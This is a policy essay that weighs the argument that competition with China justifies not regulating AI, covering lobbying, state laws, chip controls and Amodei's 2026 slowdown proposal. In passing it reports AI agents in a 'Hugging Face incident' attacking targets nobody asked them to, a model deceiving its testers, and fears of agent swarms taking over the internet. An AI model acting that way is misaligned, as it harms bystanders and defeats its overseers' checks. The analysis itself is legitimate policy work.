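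Some rules clearly do slow companies down, and the best evidence comes from China. Under a 2023 regulation, Chinese companies must register a generative AI model (one that produces text or images) with the government and test it before releasing it to the public. They ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and it must answer at least 90 per cent "correctly". According to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months.

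Abiri thinks well-designed rules can speed an industry up, and gives examples from other fields. Britain's financial regulator lets young companies test products under its supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. Companies that completed the tests later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period.

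These examples are weaker than Abiri suggests. Companies that pass a regulator's tests were probably better than their peers to begin with. The British scheme was also faster than the regulator's normal procedure, not faster than having no regulator. The 1992 reform made drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, so the drug figures show that a well-funded regulator causes less delay than a poorly funded one. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

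The first premise is therefore true of many rules, but the length of the delay matters. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the government asks to see a model for 30 days before its release, the wait is about a seventh of that lead, and a 90-day wait would be more than two-fifths. These fractions overstate the loss, because a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the finished one. And if Chinese laboratories learn partly by questioning American models, as American companies say they do, a late release delays them too.

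If only American companies observed a long moratorium on training, Chinese companies might catch up within a year or so, although they would have no newer American models to copy. Chinese competition is therefore a fairly strong argument against a unilateral pause, but a weak one against a month of testing. It is almost no argument against a law on labelling deepfakes, which wouldn't delay the training of frontier models.

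### Whether China would slow down

In January 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, praised Trump for cancelling Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks wrote that the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same, and that China obviously would not.

China had already done more to regulate AI. It began in earnest in 2021 with rules for recommendation algorithms, then turned to deepfakes and chatbots. It has since required labels on AI-generated content and addressed psychological harm to users and job losses. Sheehan says that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States in AI over the same period.

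Sheehan gives most of the credit for China's catching up to researchers, engineers and large technology companies, and some to the way Beijing regulates. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Sheehan is careful not to claim that regulation caused China to catch up, and nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without any rules.

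China was also following, which is easier than leading, so the same rules might slow a leader more. And most of the early Chinese rules were about what AI tells the public. A hawk could accept everything Sheehan says and reply that American safety advocates want to regulate something else, the development of the most capable models.

Beijing has also loosened its rules when they threatened growth. The final 2023 regulation dropped a plan to license every service in advance and an accuracy requirement that no chatbot could have met. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, thinks Beijing has been deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She and Sheehan may both be right if the rules are strict on politics and more lenient on other matters.

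The argument depends not only on China's present rules but also on the assumption that China would continue at full speed even if the United States slowed down, which nobody has tested. According to Abiri, American officials have rejected a global pause because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore it, while Beijing has warned against any international framework that might contain its own progress. Each government can cite the other's position to justify keeping its own.

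### What a Chinese lead would cost

The third premise is a comparison of two harms, so whether it holds should depend on the rule being proposed. But people have made the same argument against breaking up Facebook, limiting facial recognition, paying for copyrighted text, testing models for dangerous abilities and letting states pass AI laws, even though these measures have very different benefits. Someone who reaches the same answer for all of them probably hasn't made the comparison.

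Abiri's main reply is that leads in AI don't last. In Arena's user ratings, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Percentages of an Arena score make any lead look small, but the gap measured in months was also short. If leads are this brief, a Chinese one would be too, which makes falling behind less frightening.

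Abiri admits that trading safety for speed might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough once AI starts to speed up AI research. The third premise therefore depends largely on beliefs about AGI, a subject on which China specialists have no special knowledge.

Some of the officials who most dislike regulation no longer believe that AGI is imminent, even though that belief would best support their position. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. If he is right, a few months' lead for China would hurt American exports and worry the Pentagon, but it wouldn't determine which country dominates the world. Preventing that lead would then be a much weaker reason to go without safety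 rules.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for every rule. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's systems and stole internal details about its AI. A law requiring laboratories to guard their models against theft would take time and money to follow, but it would also help keep the American lead.

### Who has used the argument

Company heads first used China to defend their own businesses. Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes about Chinese companies for a 2018 Senate hearing, where he argued that restricting facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt to win over the Chinese government.

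Investors and lobbying groups later used the argument as a campaign slogan, and then the White House adopted it. The table lists the main examples from Transformer's and Abiri's accounts, and Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony.

| Who | When | What was at stake | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2017 | Government money for OpenAI | It had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
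| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | April 2018 | A break-up of Facebook, and limits on facial recognition | Its companies would gain |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | Rules strict enough to slow American companies | It might get ahead |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | AI safety regulation in general | Its global dominance was the greatest risk of AI |
| stopsb1047.com, which Andreessen's firm paid for | 2024 | SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing | The bill would let it "take the lead on AI" |
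| OpenAI | March 2025 | State AI laws, copyright and much else | The Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
| American Edge Project, which Meta funds | 2025 | State AI laws | A patchwork of laws would let it "surge ahead" |
| White House AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Federal and state rules | America was in a race for global dominance |
| Leading the Future, a political fund | August 2025 | Elections to Congress and state office | It would gain "global AI superiority" from the wrong policies |

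The 2017 entry is a request for money, not an argument against regulation. Altman's 2023 testimony was also milder than it looks in the table, because he asked senators at the same hearing to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. He warned against regulating badly. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

OpenAI went furthest in its March 2025 submission for the government's AI Action Plan. The company named China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including those for faster building of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. It also suggested that companies could work with the federal government voluntarily, and warned that state laws might undermine national security.

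Some of these requests are reasonable. Complying with fifty different state laws is expensive, and Google asked for a single federal framework in the same month. But a company can make that case to Congress on cost alone. The proposals in OpenAI's list have little in common except that OpenAI would benefit from all of them, which is a reason to suspect that OpenAI cited China to make them more persuasive.

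Leading the Future has the most funding. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched this super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and it raised over $100 million. Meta started two super PACs of its own.

Politicians can believe that America is racing China on AI and still support regulation. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for American AI legislation in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and write the rules for AI. Abiri finds that both parties talk about beating China. Republicans mostly warn against overregulation, while Democrats say that good rules would help America lead.

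### Two studies of the record

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote a broad set of policies. In the *Transformer* article, which is partly based on the paper, one of the four compares companies' advertisements, testimony and submissions with their contracts and investments, and quotes people who work on Chinese technology. Samm Sacks of New America told *Transformer* about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

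One finding is that companies with opposite interests both invoke competition with China. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls. Nvidia used it to argue against them, saying America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". At least one of these companies must be wrong about how to beat China. Their use of the same argument for opposite policies is good evidence that companies choose a policy first and then look for an argument to support it.

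The weakness of this method is that people who look for uses of the China argument will find them. The article doesn't report how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning China, so it can't show how much the argument added to ordinary complaints about cost. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is *Transformer*'s main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe has reason to welcome criticism of companies that resist regulation. But the article names the foundation as one of the influences behind Biden's chip controls, which makes the article more credible.

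In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) applied a more systematic method to a much smaller record, about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted short passages, usually about three lines long, into themes to find beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared. She found three: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American AI carried American values. She calls the last "AI nationalism".

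The quotations about China are milder than the race argument. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". None of the witnesses Leach quotes in this part of the study said that regulation would let China win, although Altman had said something close to it at the first hearing.

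The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, didn't think a pause would happen. In the passage Leach quotes, he blames a "gold rush" among companies. His argument doesn't depend on competition with China.

Leach writes that industry witnesses dominated the hearings and that senators took up their ideas. The first claim is less certain, because she gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Her list for the first five hearings also labels ten people as industry, but two of them, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, are professors with ties to companies. Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, so he was hardly there to speak for the industry. Leach also gives examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell how long senators talked about China.

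### Whether researchers supplied the argument

Neither study set out to test whether the speakers got their claims about China from think tanks. In the passages on AI nationalism that Leach quotes, only one witness cites any research. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, recommended a book by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford that compares how China, Europe and the United States regulate technology. He was warning the senators not to copy China's rules. He thought China regulated too much, which is roughly the opposite of what Sacks thought.

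Bradford is also an awkward authority for Gupta to cite against regulation. Bradford has since argued that Europe lags in technology mostly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and that digital regulation is a much smaller cause.

The other speakers rarely pointed to research on China either. Altman made a claim to intelligence officials that one of them later judged to be a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang's figure for Chinese spending came from a broadcaster's report of a market forecast. OpenAI's date of 2030 appears to be the target in China's 2017 plan, which was publicly available in a translation by four specialists. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, named no source when they used the argument in 2026.

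The timing also suggests that companies didn't need much help from Western research to make this argument. Zuckerberg's notes date from April 2018, before Congress created the NSCAI and a year before CSET opened. He was drawing on the alarm about the 2017 plan, or just on common sense about foreign competitors.

But researchers share the blame, because some of them had created that alarm. He and Heeks find that state officials and policy pundits largely drive the "AI cold war" story, since they see AI's military uses as crucial to national security. Think tanks have also supported the premise that being first matters. Abiri cites a 2018 CNAS report for the idea that an early leader's advantages keep growing. Lobbyists could count on senators having heard this from people with no commercial interest.

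Several of the best-known China specialists have disputed the conclusion that Chinese competition is a reason not to regulate AI. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published their 2023 article to rebut the claim that regulation would let China win, and Sheehan wrote his article for the same purpose. Toner later testified at the last of the hearings that Leach studied. So research on China helped persuade officials that China was a serious competitor, but the argument against regulation came mostly from companies and politicians.

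Better estimates of Chinese AI might not have stopped people from citing China as a reason not to regulate. In January 2025 Sacks took DeepSeek's success as proof that Trump had been right to deregulate, because the race was close. In May 2026 Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not regulating. Someone who thinks regulation is too risky both when the race is close and when America is well ahead will oppose it whether researchers overstate the threat or understate it.

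### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have made companies test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Its opponents ran the most visible campaign to use Chinese competition as an argument against a single bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

But Newsom didn't give China as a reason. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its AI in a high-risk setting. He thought this would give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about holding back innovation, which is the first premise of the argument, but he didn't add the other two. The campaign may have influenced him in private, but so may local companies, investors and the California members of Congress who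 opposed the bill. A year later, when China was no further behind, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Abiri, the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

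The moratorium was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, failed. Still, the senators had heard the warning about China many times, and it didn't keep the Republican majority united. Blackburn was more concerned with preserving state laws that protect children online and stop companies from imitating musicians' voices.

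Supporters of overriding state AI laws have kept trying. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House had previously approved ten years.

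### The order Trump postponed

The clearest case of a president using the argument to stop a measure came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before their release. Officials had drafted it after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

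Reporters found other explanations for the delay. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump with his objections, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the day or so before the signing. One of its sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to officials who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible, including some on the vice president's staff. Musk publicly denied pressing for the order to be dropped, according to PYMNTS.

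The companies were also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the voluntary testing, although they had the most advanced models to test and so should have been the first to complain if testing threatened the American lead.

Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Sheehan says the earlier version had asked for 90. The US lead over China was about the same in June as in May, so Trump evidently didn't think it ruled out testing. The argument and the lobbying together shortened a voluntary review by at most 60 days.

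A cut of 60 days might matter a lot to officials who have to test a model for unfamiliar dangers. But the administration still adopted the kind of oversight that people had argued against by citing Chinese competition, and the hacking abilities of a single American model probably contributed more to that decision than any change in officials' beliefs about China.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies and governments to slow down the improvement of AI, and Altman and Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump replied the next day that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". However, he added that the government could put guardrails in place.

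Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that there should be no moratorium, because China would overtake the United States. He extended the argument to ordinary legislation, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". China might well overtake the United States during a moratorium, but Johnson gave no reason to think that any law Congress passed quickly would have the same effect. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

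Sacks gave an odder reply, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that they wanted to slow down partly because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. If slowing down meant losing to China, a presidential adviser should have urged two of the country's leading laboratories not to. Sacks seems to have objected more to the government requiring a slowdown than to the slowdown itself.

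A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess lasting until early November so that Congress could pass safeguards first. They wrote that people might reasonably disagree about how to regulate AI but not about the need to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

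This is the best evidence that the argument has affected federal law, because the speaker largely decides what the House votes on and Johnson gave China as his reason. It isn't conclusive, because Congress was weeks from an election, its members disagreed about what a law should contain, and it had passed no broad AI law in calmer years either. Johnson may have had several reasons for not wanting a vote and given the one he thought would sound best on television.

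### What the public thinks

Voters seem to find the argument less persuasive than politicians do. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran an early experiment on it in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019. They told all the respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article saying the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, along with either a warning from Elon Musk or an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of humanity.

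Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people mildly agreed with both. The article about staying ahead made little difference to their answers. The only clear effect came from the version with Musk's warning, which reduced support for military investment.

So in 2018 it was easier to make Americans fear the race than to make them support joining it. But the experiment was about military spending, and reading a short article is not much like seeing years of advertising. People who had just read that an arms race was beginning may also have needed no further persuading to support staying ahead.

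Gallup asked a more relevant question in 2025, in a survey with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question didn't mention China, so some of the 80 per cent might have answered differently if Gallup had told them that China would take the lead. Researchers could test this by giving that warning to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about a specific rule, such as 30 days of testing.

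Republican politicians can't assume that their voters agree with them, either. When Trump called off the signing in May 2026, Fortune reported that much of his movement favoured regulating AI.

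## Chinese competition as an argument for chip controls and safety

Some of the people most worried about AI also cite competition from China, but they draw a different conclusion from the companies that want to avoid regulation. They want to keep advanced chips out of China, partly for the sake of safety. They argue that slowing China down would give American laboratories time to be careful, because a laboratory with a two-year lead can stop to work out why its newest model deceives its testers, and one with a month's lead can't.

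### How a lead could buy time

For this argument to work, chip controls have to lengthen the American lead, and American laboratories have to spend the extra time on safety. Safety researchers also need to know how to use it. And China's reaction must not do more harm than the extra time does good, for instance by ruling out an agreement.

If both countries improved at the same speed, American laboratories could slow down by a total of seven months, their average lead, before Chinese laboratories caught up. Chip controls could slow Chinese laboratories too. If a chip shortage limited them to ten months' worth of American progress each year, American laboratories could give up two months of progress every year, indefinitely, without losing any of their lead.

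The gap has not grown in this way. The United States has restricted China's access to chips since October 2022, yet in the summer of 2026 China was still only six to eight months behind. DeepSeek's founder had complained about the controls, and without them China might have caught up completely. If so, the controls have preserved a lead but have not steadily added the extra months that the argument depends on.

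The main objection is that American companies will keep racing even when the country leads China, because each company is much closer to its American rivals. A company that stopped for six months might still be ahead of DeepSeek, but it would have lost its customers to a competitor in San Francisco. Chip controls do not reduce this domestic competition. They were in force for almost four years before the head of a leading American laboratory proposed using the lead to slow down.

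### From CSET to the 2022 controls

CSET researchers were studying China's dependence on foreign chips well before the Biden administration imposed its chip controls. Saif Khan wrote several papers there on how the United States and its allies could use their control of chipmaking equipment, then joined the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, also joined the council and ran its work on technology. He later went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy. Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan had moved from CSET to the White House too, although Matheny left for RAND a few months before the controls came out.

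In 2021 the NSCAI wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a conference held by Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project that a couple of generations was no longer enough. He wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* begins its history of the controls with that phrase. Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October, the administration announced rules that stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. The rules also restricted the equipment China would need to make its own.

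Officials justified the controls by pointing to China's military and its human rights abuses, and didn't mention losing control of AI. A week after the announcement, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, was still asking members of a forum for effective altruists what the rules would mean for existential risk. The effective altruism movement funds much of the research on AI safety. That December, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) worried instead that the administration might have squandered leverage it would need later, since a threat to cut off China's chips only works while China is still buying them.

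The careers of Khan and Chhabra are good evidence that research at CSET influenced the chip controls, but much weaker evidence that fear of runaway AI did, because both men worked on national security and the hawks already favored controls. In 2019, before anyone from CSET had gone to work for Biden, the Trump administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

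### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Hendrycks

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI before he wrote *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought the world was much more likely to get through the arrival of superintelligence safely if America led China by a year or two rather than a month or two. Much of his advice was about keeping that lead. He wanted laboratories to guard their secrets against Chinese spies, and he wanted the largest data centres built in America. But he also wanted the United States to build superintelligence soon, as a government project. He later started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he now has a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

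Dario Amodei set out an "entente strategy" that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build powerful AI first. It would use the AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, which Matheny was running by then.

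In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI would help to build better AI. But a country that uses a six-month lead to race out of China's reach can't use the same months to test its models for safety. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, had already called the entente a delusion. He argued that winning the race would not help the democracies, because nobody knew how to control the AI they would be hurrying to build.

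Anthropic made its own case in a 2026 paper on competition between the United States and China. Jeffrey Ding, who has mocked the company for expecting AGI soon, would not accept its timetable. The timetable matters a lot because chip controls have to hold until AGI arrives, and if that takes thirty years rather than three, China has plenty of time to learn to make the chips itself.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought that a large lead could itself be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), he, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it.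 They still wanted governments to track advanced chips, largely to keep them away from terrorists, and America to make more of its own chips.

Schmidt and Wang were not inclined to play China down, but they had concluded that seeking the largest possible lead was a mistake. Their alternative also has a weakness, because it requires each side to be able to see how close the other is. If China could hide its progress, or if Washington wrongly believed that it was doing so, the threat of sabotage could start a war.

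### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei finally proposed giving up some of the lead. He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

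His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Companies would keep training models throughout but take long enough over each one to make it safe.

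Amodei also said the time should be used to study the models' dangers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving the evaluators access, and it did not promise to slow down by itself.

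*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and summarises Amodei's passage on China, in which he said that the democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He argued that Chinese developers would run the risks that American ones were taking care to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

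These requests make sense given the size of the US lead over China. Amodei wanted a lead of a year or two, which was probably more than the United States had. Closing that gap would require slowing China down or reaching an agreement with Beijing. He asked for both, although the chip controls make an agreement harder to reach.

### How the critics answered

China's commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Stan observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, interviewed several Chinese researchers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei was asking for restrictions to hold China back while admitting that he would eventually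 need its cooperation.

Xiang's objection is the best of these, because Amodei was asking Beijing to join an arrangement designed to keep it behind. Governments have negotiated arms control from a position of strength, but they usually offered something in return. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described the plan as cooperating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

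The same newspaper soon went further in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), where Chinese experts said that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do it. Ma fairly describes the problem that Amodei's second step is meant to solve. The containment claim fits the Trump administration badly, because the administration had agreed to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips.

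Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agreed with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on. But he asked what China would be leading in. One country might have the better model for mathematics and the other more robots in its factories. A drone fleet also requires minerals, engineers, assembly lines and trained soldiers. He wanted Amodei to name a specific ability that would let China defeat American defences, and to say how long the advantage would last. He also thought an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

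Bauschard was less fair when he accused Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese developers would run that risk, and he discusses military dominance only as a possibility if they avoid it. Bauschard's question about what a lead consists of is much harder to answer. Amodei's limit on slowing down depends on measuring the lead, but China is months behind in models, far behind in computing power and ahead in industrial robots.

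Other critics worried about who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but didn't want the industry to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would benefit Beijing. He sided with Donald Trump, who, like Mike Johnson, had responded to Amodei by saying that America had to stay ahead. In November, Amodei partly addressed Karpf's objection by outlining a law that would require audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

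Foreign-policy institutes took the idea seriously too. Within two days, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected its experts' assessments of the companies' commitments and of the danger to humanity. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) put the question to Kyle Chan and his colleague Elham Tabassi, and also asked whether fears about extinction distracted from more immediate threats. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, American companies may have more room to slow down than Amodei allowed, although Chinese companies that do want AGI would still be close behind.

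### The case for selling chips

Nvidia and much of the Trump administration argued that America would win by selling its technology as widely as possible. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Trump in 2025 that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to have none. Trump then let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with earlier controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

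This argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep buying American chips if they can, and will build a rival industry if they can't. That is probably true of the companies, most of which would rather have Nvidia's chips. But the Chinese government wants self-sufficiency and won't let its industry become dependent on American chips, whatever Washington decides to sell. Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips altogether.

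Sellers can reply that the controls have failed anyway. Phenomenal World presents DeepSeek's success as a dilemma for defenders of the controls. Either DeepSeek managed without the banned chips, so Chinese progress doesn't depend on them, or it obtained them illegally, so the ban doesn't work. But the controls could also slow Chinese companies down without stopping them, since they can make chips scarcer and more expensive even if some banned chips get through. The case for the controls only requires that China be further behind than it would have been without them, though nobody has measured by how much.

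The sellers have an obvious interest in exports, and the timing of their argument makes it less credible. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025. By September, after Trump had changed his mind, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD was describing exports as an opportunity to spread American technology around the world, though she accepted that the most advanced chips should remain controlled. The two camps therefore disagree partly about which chips to restrict, and both say their approach will keep America ahead.

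The administration has since partly returned to the controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers will also need licences for five more countries. Amodei had asked for action on remote access two months earlier, but the new rule may owe little to him. Bessent had also been challenging Lutnick inside the White House, and the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating a Singapore data-centre company since 2024 on suspicion that foreign firms were diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

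### Whether safety advocates helped the race narrative

Critics of the race narrative say that safety advocates made it respectable. A senator who might dismiss Meta's warnings about China as lobbying may listen to someone who also says that AI could kill everyone and wants the government to regulate his own company. Amodei himself offers a version of the race narrative when he says that slowing down by more than a certain amount means losing.

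The advocates adopted a narrative that already existed. Mark Zuckerberg cited China as an argument against regulation in 2018, and the NSCAI issued its warnings three years before *Situational Awareness* came out. Amodei agreed with the Treasury secretary about the danger of a Chinese lead, but the secretary could have reached that view without him. The advocates added the belief that a lead of a few months could decide who controls the world, which makes second place look far worse than it does in an ordinary contest over technology. Aschenbrenner's readers included people close to power, such as Ivanka Trump, who recommended his essay to her followers in September 2024.

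The advocates can reasonably answer that politicians will ask about China whether or not anyone else brings it up. An advocate with nothing to say about China would have lost the argument to Johnson. Advocates can reply to his objection with chip controls, which offer a way to regulate American companies without giving China the lead. People can also support the controls because they think China might misuse powerful AI or start racing to AGI later, without claiming that it is racing now.

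Not all safety advocates make this argument. Tegmark rejected the entente. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* are also critical, and both raise concerns about catastrophe.

Washington's response to the advice is better evidence for the charge. It has had binding controls on China's chips since 2022, though it has at times loosened them. It has relied mostly on voluntary measures for the safety of American models, including the 30-day testing that Trump asked for in June 2026 and a White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Politicians accepted the part of the argument that restricted China much more readily than the part that restricted American companies. The advocates could have foreseen that and made their support for a larger lead conditional on rules about how to use it. Amodei came close to doing so in September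 2026, nearly two years after he proposed the entente.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

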